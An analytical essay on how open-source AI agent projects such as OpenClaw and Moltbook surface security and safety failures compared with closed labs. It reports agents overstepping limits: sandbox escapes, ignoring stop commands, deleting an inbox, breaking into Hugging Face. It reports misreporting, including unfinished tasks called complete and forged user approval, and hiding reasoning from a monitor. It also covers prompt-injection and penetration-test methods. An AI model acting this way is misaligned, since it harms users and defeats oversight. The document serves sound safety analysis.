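Publicity seems to make vendors act faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and the security website SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the report, possibly because they lacked its analysis and its established contacts.

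These estimates depend on comparing similar flaws. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examined the group's data from 2001–2003 and found that, before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. This was probably because people reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors prioritized those. After adjustment for severity and other differences, an unpatched flaw in open-source software was about 24% more likely to be patched on any given day than a comparable flaw in closed software. The statistical model explained little of the variation in patch times, so the open-source advantage looks real but modest, and it may have changed in the two decades since the data was collected.

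It's less clear how these findings apply to agents, because the person who receives a report may be unable to fix the flaw. A community project's maintainers can fix the harness and restrict the agent with long-established isolation tools, but only the lab that trained the model can change how the model responds to a prompt injection. Someone who reports a model failure only to the community project may put pressure on people who can't fix it.

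### Whether attackers benefit more

Ransbotham, in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, explains why openness might help both defenders and attackers. Before a release, outsiders who read the code may catch a flaw while it is still harmless. After the release, attackers can read the same code to learn how a known flaw works and how best to exploit it.

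Sam Ransbotham of Boston College tested this on about 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. According to HITBSecNews' *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010), he matched two years of alerts with information about the flaws and the software involved. He concluded, as LinuxInsider quoted him, that flaws in open-source software were more likely to be exploited than flaws in closed software, that exploitation spread sooner and further, and that attackers made more attempts.

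Even so, Ransbotham did not conclude that open-source software is less secure. Xakep (2010) reported two of his reasons: open-source developers tend to catch more flaws before release, and the flaws in open and closed software may differ in importance. The study measures the danger from each known flaw, but users care about the danger from the whole program. As a hypothetical example, if attackers exploit 30% of the ten flaws left in an open program after release and 20% of the twenty left in a closed one, they exploit three flaws in the open program and four in the closed one.

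Other specialists doubted the comparison itself. A practitioner who signed as dave wrote in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), a post to the security mailing list Dailydave, that the conclusions needed far more analysis and that better analysis would probably contradict them. The alerts may be one source of error. An intrusion detection system counts only the attacks it recognises, and defenders may find it easier to write detection rules when they can read the code under attack. That would raise the count for open-source software even if attackers treated open-source and closed-source software alike.

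Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded network traffic from four sites and found no attempt to exploit the Heartbleed flaw before 7 April 2014, although the code had been public for two years. Attempts began within 24 hours of the announcement and came from almost 700 sources, hundreds of them within days. Four sites are too few to rule out a careful attack elsewhere. Still, these records suggest that an open project faces its greatest risk when it announces a flaw, and that the risk depends mostly on how quickly people install the fix.

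### When a report costs almost nothing to write

All of this research assumes that finding a flaw, or at least writing a convincing report of one, takes skill and time. Language models have removed much of the need for either. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, an open-source data-transfer program that a great many other products rely on, stopped paying bounties for security reports. According to OpenClaw's blog, they had been overwhelmed by reports that sounded technical and referred to real functions in the code but described nothing an attacker could use. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, called it "death by a thousand slops", slop being slang for worthless AI output.

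A hypothetical example shows why a bounty attracts such reports. Suppose the reward is $3,000. A skilled person who spends $1,000 worth of time on a report will want at least a one in three chance that it is valid. Someone who can generate a report for $1 will profit on average even if only one in 1,000 is valid, because each report earns an average of $3 (1/1,000 × $3,000). But if a maintainer needs an hour to check each report, checking those 1,000 reports takes 1,000 hours and finds one flaw.

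A flood of reports can leave a project worse off even if the number of genuine ones rises. Suppose a team can check twelve reports a week. It used to receive six, of which three were genuine, and it fixed all three flaws. Now it receives sixty, of which six are genuine. If the team can't tell which are genuine in advance, it will check twelve roughly at random and find 1.2 genuine flaws on average. It will therefore fix fewer than half as many flaws as before, even though outsiders are finding twice as many.

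Open agent projects also receive many invalid security reports. OpenClaw's maintainers received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026 and closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Ending payments for reports removes only one motive for sending invalid ones. Steinberger wrote that every published flaw in OpenClaw is "a career trophy", so people who want the reputation will keep sending reports. He would rather have a rough report that reproduces the problem than a polished one that doesn't, which makes sense because a working demonstration shifts much of the work of checking to the reporter.

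The writer Drew Breunig sees the same imbalance in contributions of code. Commits (saved sets of changes) by Anthropic's Claude Code had reached an average of about 1,000 added lines each, while older estimates he cites say a human programmer writes 10 to 100 lines a day. Reviewers have not sped up to match. Breunig's main argument is an opinion rather than a measurement, and he also notes that good contributions are increasing and that changes to curl have risen sharply. But he thinks the job of Raymond's eyeballs has changed and is now "to find bugs before they reach the software".

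AI can also help with the checking, and OpenClaw's maintainers already use it to scan code and sort reports. This will relieve the shortage only if the tools are reliable enough for maintainers to reject reports without reading them. Otherwise someone still has to understand the software well enough to judge the reports, and OpenSSL had too few such people in 2014.

### From a published fix to a safer user

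A fix protects only the people who install it. After Heartbleed, the operators of all but five of the 100 most popular websites had patched within 24 hours. Patching among the top million sites stopped after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites in that group were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

Many operators also left the repair incomplete. Since attackers might already have copied a site's private key, a safe repair meant replacing both the key and the certificate issued for it. Among sites that were still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Durumeric and colleagues then contacted operators who had not patched, in two waves so that they could compare notified operators with those not yet notified. Notification increased patching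 by 47%, so many operators were evidently willing to fix the problem once someone told them about it directly.

Openness therefore improved security when people were looking for flaws, someone had the time and responsibility to fix them, and users installed the fixes. OpenBSD met the first two conditions because its developers treated security as their own job. OpenSSL had millions of dependants but too few people to find and fix flaws until companies paid for more. Even then, a fix could not protect a website whose operator didn't install it.

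Community agents may struggle most with the last condition. An agent that someone set up on a spare computer in January and then forgot is much like a neglected web server, but it may also still be reading its owner's email. A lab that runs an agent on its own servers can install a fix for every customer at once. It can also use a community project's published fix long before most of the project's users do, if someone at the lab reads the advisories.

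## How community agents bring failures to light

### The arithmetic of discovery

Before anyone can fix a failure, somebody has to run into it and report it. Suppose a failure occurs with probability *p* in each session with an agent, and people report a fraction *r* of its occurrences. If sessions are independent of one another, the chance that *n* sessions produce at least one report is:

1 − (1 − pr)^n

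If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a test team that runs 5,000 sessions and reports every failure has about a 5% chance of catching it. A community that runs a million sessions will almost certainly report it if members report every failure. If they report only one failure in a thousand, the chance drops to about 1%, a fifth of the test team's, even though the failure will have happened about ten times. For rare failures, the chance of a report depends almost entirely on *n* × *p* × *r*, the number of sessions times the failure rate times the share of failures reported.

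Labs also have enormous numbers of users. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that Muse, an agent system Meta released in September, quickly passed four million users. Community projects would have little to add if finding failures depended only on the number of users.

Community agents have an advantage because some failures have a much higher *p* in the setups their users choose. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* described what set OpenClaw apart in early 2026: it could read private data, take in material from strangers, send messages out and keep a memory between sessions. An injected instruction could therefore sit in a memory file and take effect much later. Suppose a failure needs all four of these features and occurs once in 1,000 sessions with them. In a product that lacks one of them, *p* is zero, so even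 a billion sessions will not reveal the failure. If people report only one failure in twenty, 60,000 community sessions with all four features still give about a 95% chance of at least one report.

Agents that could act in unconstrained environments were common outside the labs. According to Matias and Zhang, half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were meant to run in such environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Community projects have an advantage in finding these agents' failures only until the labs offer similar agents to their own customers.

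### What users and developers reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) presents the broadest collection of security complaints about OpenClaw. The researchers, from York University in Canada, gathered more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security. People read all of them and kept 162, which had attracted 1,787 comments. The researchers also took 358 issues labelled as security-related from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. Two people judged each item independently, and a third settled disagreements.

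Akhond and colleagues classified the reports with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software mistakes. One report can describe several weaknesses, so the 342 reports yielded 521 instances across 59 classes. They then sorted the classes into eight groups.

| Group | Instances | Share | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | The agent can use accounts or tools that its user never meant it to use |
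| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files appear in replies, logs or control panels |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Text from outside changes what the agent does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | An untrusted add-on runs with the agent's privileges |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | The agent keeps login details in plain text |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | An interface accepts connections it should refuse |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | The agent repeats a failing task and runs up a bill |
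| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |

Akhond and colleagues caution that these reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities. A label means that a report contained evidence of a type of weakness, but the researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit it. Some posts describe the writer's own experience. One user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours, and another user's agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Other posts contain warnings. The words in the paper's title come from a post about what a malicious email *could* do, and a different post repeats a count of exposed control panels. The 162 posts therefore contain fewer than 162 independent discoveries, and some of what they report was already in the news.

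The collection could also be missing many reports. The researchers found nothing relevant in a sample of 200 posts that both models had rejected, but a sample that size can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%. Among roughly 24,000 rejected posts, that rate would mean about 360 missed reports, more than twice as many as the study kept. Akhond and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

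They also extracted 543 suggested mitigations from 315 of the Reddit comments. Of these, 27% involved limiting what the agent can access, 17% isolating it, 14% monitoring it and 12% vetting add-ons. Protecting credentials, requiring human approval and restricting network connections made up about 10% each. One commenter advised giving an agent its own GitHub credential that could propose changes but do nothing else. Most of this is standard security practice, so a lab would learn little about technique from it, but it could learn which protections users were having to add themselves.

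Some of the GitHub issues led to lasting safeguards. In one case, users had trouble seeing what they were being asked to approve, so the fix added a screen that showed pending actions and required explicit consent. In another, poor logging made the effects of prompt injection hard to detect, so the maintainers improved the logs.

### What an advisory count leaves out

When OpenClaw's maintainers accept a report of a flaw, they can publish a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and its fix. The project's repository listed 647 advisories on 27 August 2026. OpenClaw's documentation warns that this figure is not a count of defects an attacker could exploit now, or a score for comparing products. It gives the example of Hermes Agent, a rival whose code is also public. Hermes Agent had no advisories in its own repository on that date, but other organisations had published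 records of flaws in it. The difference mostly reflects where and how people record flaws, and how many people are looking for them.

The number of advisories also exaggerates the number of different lessons. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories dated between 31 January and 15 April by the part of the system they affected. Of these, 77 concerned the component that decides which commands an agent may run. It tried to predict what a command would do from its text, and people kept finding new ways to write forbidden commands so that they looked permitted. Another 119 concerned connections to messaging apps. OpenClaw supported fifteen apps, each with its own code for checking who had sent a message, and this code repeatedly made the same mistake of relying on sender details that could change. A lab that read all 196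 advisories might learn only two general lessons, though both are useful.

### Familiar weaknesses and new combinations

Most of the flaws would be familiar to any security engineer. Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed 470 advisories, and the largest group, 121, concerned the gateway, the central program that authenticates connections and routes messages between the other parts. Only 11 concerned the agent's context, the text the model processes. Two concerned the connection to the model's supplier, and one concerned communication between agents.

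These numbers understate the problems specific to agents because an advisory normally announces a code change. OpenClaw's maintainers cannot change how a model responds to an injection. They also reject reports that merely object to an agent running commands, since that is its purpose. In the York study, by contrast, injection made up 16.7% of the instances, although that category includes ordinary input-validation failures as well as attacks on the model.

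A familiar weakness can also become more dangerous inside an agent. In a conventional program, an excessive permission usually does no harm until an attacker finds it, but an agent may use it during a harmless task, with no attacker involved. Akhond and colleagues illustrated this with a reconstruction that used dummy passwords. A user asks the agent to help debug a project. The agent searches the configuration files, a normal step in debugging, and includes the passwords it finds there in its reply.

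Akhond and colleagues describe several other ways the pieces interact. A tool may have broader powers than the request requires. An add-on inherits the user's trust in the agent, which is how malicious skills do their damage. An agent that runs all night can repeat a small error thousands of times, and without a log the user may never learn why. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) adds memory corruption to this list. If an attacker gets a false rule into an agent's long-term memory, the rule can affect tasks long after the email or web page that carried it is gone.

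Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws that together led from a model's tool call to control of the computer without any authentication. Each was rated moderate or high on its own. OpenClaw handled trust separately in each part, so repairing one part did little to prevent combinations like this. Volunteers who receive and fix reports one at a time are poorly placed to notice such combinations, and it took academics with access to the whole public record to find this one.

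Flaws in OpenClaw's code may also matter to companies that build proprietary agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these agents often imitate influential open projects or start from copies of their code. Copied code includes the original's mistakes, and even a company that copies only the design may repeat an error such as judging commands by their text.

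### An inbox deleted without an attacker

In February 2026, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of Summer Yue's emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and it kept going despite several commands to stop. Nobody had attacked the agent. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, record that it later acknowledged violating her instructions. That acknowledgement is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of an error without access to what went wrong.

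AI Digests' *OpenClaw Wiped a Security Researcher's Inbox After She Told It No* (2026) attributes the overridden constraint to the agent's memory management. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, a harness typically replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model no longer receives that instruction. This diagnosis comes from a news digest, not a technical investigation, but it fits the facts about the lost instruction. If it is right, a tester with a short conversation and a small mailbox would probably never have seen the failure, while someone with years of real email quite likely would.

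The condensing of memory does not explain why the commands to stop had no effect, since those were new messages. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how OpenClaw's gateway queues messages that arrive for the same session, so the commands may not have reached the model until it had finished its current work. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has shown that it happened to Yue. If the faults lay in the condensing of memory and in the queue, better training of the model would not have fixed either.

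The case also shows how much *r* depends on who the user is. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies heavily on news stories, lists it with a Business Insider article. Yue's job in AI alignment at Meta made the story newsworthy. Someone in an unrelated job who lost the same emails would probably have restored a backup and uninstalled the program without reporting the failure.

Labs can learn of problems without a public report. According to AI Digests, Google's systems flagged the automated traffic that OpenClaw generated, and Google restricted the accounts of paying subscribers, who had noticed nothing wrong. A company whose model powers a community agent sees at least part of what the agent is doing, so it is harder to tell whether the company learned of a failure from the community or from its own logs.

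### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment meant to provoke agent failures where researchers could record everything. A group led by Natalie Shapira at Northeastern University ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks in February. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and access to a shared Discord server, and they could edit their own instruction files. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others trying to make them fail.

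In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret from its owner. Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset its email account on the machine. It asked her to confirm, and she did. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail, without any reliable check that the password was gone. Ash was right to ask for confirmation before a destructive step, but it should have asked its owner instead of the researcher. A rule requiring agents to get approval for such steps also needs to specify who can give it.

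Other failures involved no trickery. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages over and over because they had not told it when the task was finished. They spent several days rewording the request before they decided to limit replies to unread messages. They also saw agents report unfinished tasks as complete. The agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to, and usually asked people for detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues counted ten vulnerabilities and six instances of safe behaviour. These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because the study looked for examples, and one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible.

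Steinberger complained that Shapira and colleagues had disabled OpenClaw's guardrails, given the agents broad access and no sandbox, and then presented the results as what users get by default. He is right about much of this. The researchers state that they removed restrictions on tools, gave some agents administrator rights, and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting several people who don't trust one another share an agent. They call their setup a homemade system for many users. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing and command approval are off by default, so in those two respects the experiment was closer to an ordinary installation than he implied. Its isolated virtual machines also protected the researchers' own computers better than a default installation would have.

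Steinberger's answer to the failures is to give each group of people who trust one another a separate agent with separate credentials. That works for a personal assistant but is less help to a company that wants one assistant for a whole office. Such a company will still have to work out whose instructions the assistant should follow.

The study is mixed evidence about hobbyists, because most of the people who discovered the failures were academics. The community contributed an agent that the researchers could take apart, reconfigure and observe in full. The link to the labs' models is also partial, since four of the six agents, including Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and only two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Anthropic could learn about agent design from all six, but could learn directly about its own model only from those two.

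### Moltbook

Moltbook was a much larger and less controlled experiment. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post, and most of them ran on OpenClaw. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and proposing a private language that people couldn't read. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* listed several alarming stories, including one in which an agent with the goal of saving the environment supposedly locked its owner out of all his accounts until he unplugged it. The newsletter added that pranksters, or owners prompting their agents for effect, could have produced such posts.

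People almost immediately doubted the stories about Moltbook, which would have revealed a great deal about how agents behave together if they were true. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that many of the most popular screenshots were fake, and that several posts about private communication seemed to advertise commercial services. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found its database open to the internet and learned that about 17,000 human accounts controlled all of them. The news site 404 Media then found that people could post as any agent.

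Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post will disturb the pattern. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

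An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 12 hours and 3 hours has the same mean gap but scores about 1.2. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, none of which began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts showing signs of human involvement, one to the platform's own suggestions and one to an account with a mixed pattern.

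A security breach made it possible to check the method. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, as one would expect if people were closely involved with them. This does not prove that people dictated the posts, since an attentive owner might reconnect an agent quickly and then leave it alone.

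*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but disputes that irregular posting is good evidence of human involvement. An agent may post at odd times because another account mentioned it, because the site limited its requests, or because its owner closed the laptop or ran out of tokens. It can also wake on schedule and post nothing. The 54.8% may therefore include many agents that wrote without help. The number of posts is no better a guide to who wrote them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. A program almost certainly sent them, but a person may well have decided what they said.

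Platformer gives a reason to think that agents did write much of the ordinary chatter. When the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook, it produced posts much like the others. Claude, the model behind many of the agents, was already known to drift towards talk of consciousness when two copies converse. On this view, Moltbook confirmed publicly and on a larger scale what researchers had already seen.

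Moltbook is most useful as evidence where it doesn't matter who wrote a post. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content. An injection is equally dangerous to the next agent that reads it whether a person or a program wrote it. The open database was also a real flaw with a clear cause. A lab would have been unwise to change anything based on Moltbook's evidence of conspiracies among agents, and it could have got better evidence by running its own models in a closed forum.

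### Incidents that users posted

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for failures more systematically. They searched X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They were looking for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the user or developer, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an explicit instruction.

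The search returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents. In a trial on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. Still, 516 incidents only just reached the threshold, and only one scored 8.

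In one case, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which contained no direction to do anything like this.

Yue's inbox is one case in the collection, and many of the others came from the labs' own products. OpenAI's Codex wrote a file after noting that it was in read-only mode. Google's Gemini, restricted to planning, started a second agent that had permission to make changes. Claude wrote itself a message authorising a website's release and then attributed it to the user. People using commercial agents also discover failures and publish them, so public reporting does not require an open project.

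Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. The number of reports depends on *n* × *p* × *r*, and the collection can't separate the three, so the rise doesn't establish that models were becoming more deceptive. OpenClaw and several more capable models appeared during these months, so people were running many more agents. They may also have become more eager to share evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all of these possibilities. The same problem affects the project's later figures. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases for July, almost twice the number for June.

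The collection has other weaknesses. Screenshots can be fake. Users of X are disproportionately technical, and professionals often can't share conversations from work. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the request, and the researchers concede that the most harmful incidents are often the easiest to explain this way. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, although one coding agent deleted a service that held two and a half years of student submissions.

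Much of the behaviour that Shaffer Shane and colleagues report was already known. They present their cases largely as proof that behaviour previously seen in experiments also happens in ordinary use, which matters because critics had complained that the experiments were contrived. So researchers, some of them at the labs, had described many of these failures before the public met them. Only a few observations looked new. One was that models sometimes mistook a real conversation for a test and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. Another, which the researchers could not verify, was that a model had tried to hide its reasoning from a second model whose job was to summarise it.

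### Whether openness made OpenClaw safer quickly

In an April post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger wrote that "being open is why we got safer quickly, in public". Supporting this claim requires separate evidence that people found flaws quickly, that the maintainers fixed them quickly, and that openness was the reason.

The dates strongly support the first part. Suwansathit and colleagues divide the early advisories into three waves, and totals from OpenClaw extend the record, with 535 advisories published by 30 April and 647 by 27 August. The figures in the last two rows of the table are approximate because each is the difference between two totals.

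| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January – 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17–28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March – 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16–30 April | 65 | 4.3 |
| 1 May – 27 August | 112 | 0.9 |

Publishing OpenClaw's code allowed strangers to search it for flaws, but they did so because the project became famous. OpenClaw had been public since November, and the first wave of scrutiny, a coordinated audit, began only when it became famous at the end of January. Hermes Agent, which has public code but no advisories of its own, also suggests that publishing code is not enough.

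The evidence on fixes is more mixed. The maintainers fixed authentication errors, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in the approval process, sometimes giving up features that ordinary users liked. They moved functions out of the core program to leave less to attack, and began testing every proposed change on complete agent tasks. At the time of the York study, they had closed 137 of the 180 GitHub issues that described concrete problems, though closing an issue does not always mean fixing it. But the second wave arrived while they were still merging patches for the first. Advisories about the component that checks commands rose from 46 in the February count to 77 by mid-April, so early repairs had not removed the underlying mistake.

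The decline after April is encouraging if it means that fewer flaws remained, which is how Steinberger reads the drop in incoming reports. But people may also have lost interest, as they did with older bug bounty programmes when new ones opened. The maintainers had also documented expected behaviour, which gave them grounds to reject more reports. The OpenBSD researchers faced the same ambiguity even with seven and a half years of data.

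It is hard to credit openness alone for the improvement, because Steinberger says that Nvidia contributed engineers, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provided a tool for finding flaws. Openness helped attract these companies, which could inspect the code and had begun to depend on it. A closed product with the same help might have improved as fast. Settling the question would require a comparable closed agent with dated reports and fixes.

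Akhond and colleagues argue that developers should build isolation and approval into an agent, since users who keep recommending these protections to one another are making up for their absence. Steinberger holds that OpenClaw serves one trusted person, for whom such limits are often a nuisance. In late August, after 647 advisories, the maintainers still left both protections off by default. Someone who installed OpenClaw that week and kept the default settings got much better code than users had in January, but the agent could still run commands on their computer without asking.

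## What closed labs find for themselves

OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 as an agent before hobbyists could build one with it. The company published the *GPT-4 System Card* with the model on 14 March 2023, about two weeks before Auto-GPT appeared. The card describes an experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the model-testing organisation METR. ARC put an early version of GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether an agent with a little money and a rented server could earn more money and set up copies of itself. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online. In one test, the model told a worker that it needed help with a CAPTCHA because it had a vision impairment.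 ARC's preliminary conclusion was that the model was ineffective at replicating on its own.

OpenAI therefore knew before Auto-GPT's users did that GPT-4 could run as an agent and would struggle with long tasks. But in its tests, ARC could not fine-tune the model or use the version that OpenAI released, which could process longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem. None of the tasks listed in the system card gave the agent access to an ordinary person's mailbox or checked whether a stranger's text could redirect it. ARC was looking for signs that the model might escape human control, while Auto-GPT's users were more likely to end up with an agent stuck in a loop.

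### Red teams, staff and records

The labs now have several sources of safety knowledge of their own. One is the red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes an internal test in which Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment. The model got out, sent a message to a researcher and published details of what it had done. The test was designed to show whether the model could escape, but the publication was a surprise. Red teams depend on somebody thinking of the right test, so they are better at measuring known dangers than at discovering new ones.

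Employees who use agents for their own work can discover failures that no one planned to test for. OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents, up from roughly 40% (Constantin, 2026). The figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex, but its staff probably do use the product heavily.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems the company found after giving some employees access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up. In another case, the model disguised a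 login credential to get it past a security scanner, and its explanation openly gave this as the purpose.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This is good evidence that internal use can produce safety knowledge without help from hobbyists. It also suggests that a lab could use an outside report by building a test from it, though an internal failure is easier to turn into a test because the lab already has the model, the full log and the environment.

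Lab employees can find some failures first because they run models that the public does not have. But they mostly work with company accounts on company machines, so they are less likely to discover problems that arise when an agent manages somebody's family correspondence for six months. Labs can learn about some of those situations from their customers' traffic, as Google did when its systems flagged requests from OpenClaw. Even when they detect unusual activity this way, they may be unable to tell whether the user wanted it.

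### Two proprietary agents under test

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes two cases in which companies made the elementary mistakes found in OpenClaw, despite having security teams and formal reviews. In 2025, a team from IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products, with permission, to see what a real attacker could do.

The first product was an assistant that diagnosed and repaired bugs when a developer tagged a report on GitHub. Anyone who could file a report could include instructions in it, and the testers found a way to format these so that they reached the model but were hidden from the developer. The company that made the product had treated the tag as consent to anything the assistant did. It had also restricted the assistant to approved commands, but some of those could start other programs. The testers gained control of the machine the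 assistant ran on, and from there could reach copies of users' code.

The second product let customers design their own agents. It ran their code with few restrictions because its developers assumed customers would add safeguards before using the agents for real work. The testers again reached the underlying system. They also found data left over from earlier sessions, so one customer might see another's files. At one point the model identified code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

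OpenClaw's developers similarly judged commands by their text and left isolation to the user. Closed development evidently did not prevent these mistakes in either product. But two products are a small sample, and the paper does not name the companies. The first assistant ran on openly available models that its developer hosted. These tests are therefore evidence about proprietary software in general, but only weak evidence about the frontier labs.

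The IBM team reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 and found allowlists for users and tools, optional containers and a scanner for skills. On paper, this is more protection than either closed product had when the team attacked it. However, the settings overlapped in ways that users could easily get wrong, and because the main session ran outside the sandbox by default, an injected instruction could in theory make the agent switch off its own protections. The team did not retest the closed products, so its review does not establish whether they became safer.

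The companies learned in 2025 that command lists were unreliable, before OpenClaw published its first advisories. The findings became public only in 2026, and OpenClaw's maintainers had to discover the problem again.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. This happened during ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of how well models can attack software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

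OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Without being asked to, the agents got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and attacked another company while looking for ways to pass the test. The incident was a failure of alignment, because the models pursued a good score by means their developers did not want, and of containment, because they got out of the sandbox.

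OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that allows a fairly exact account of what it noticed and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the evaluation, and they decide that it can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down |
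| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first observation to understand what its agents had done. The people who led the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although colleagues had seen it in May. Von Hippel's point about sticky information seems to apply inside a company too. The lab had the relevant facts, but the people who could have stopped the evaluation did not have them in a form they could use.

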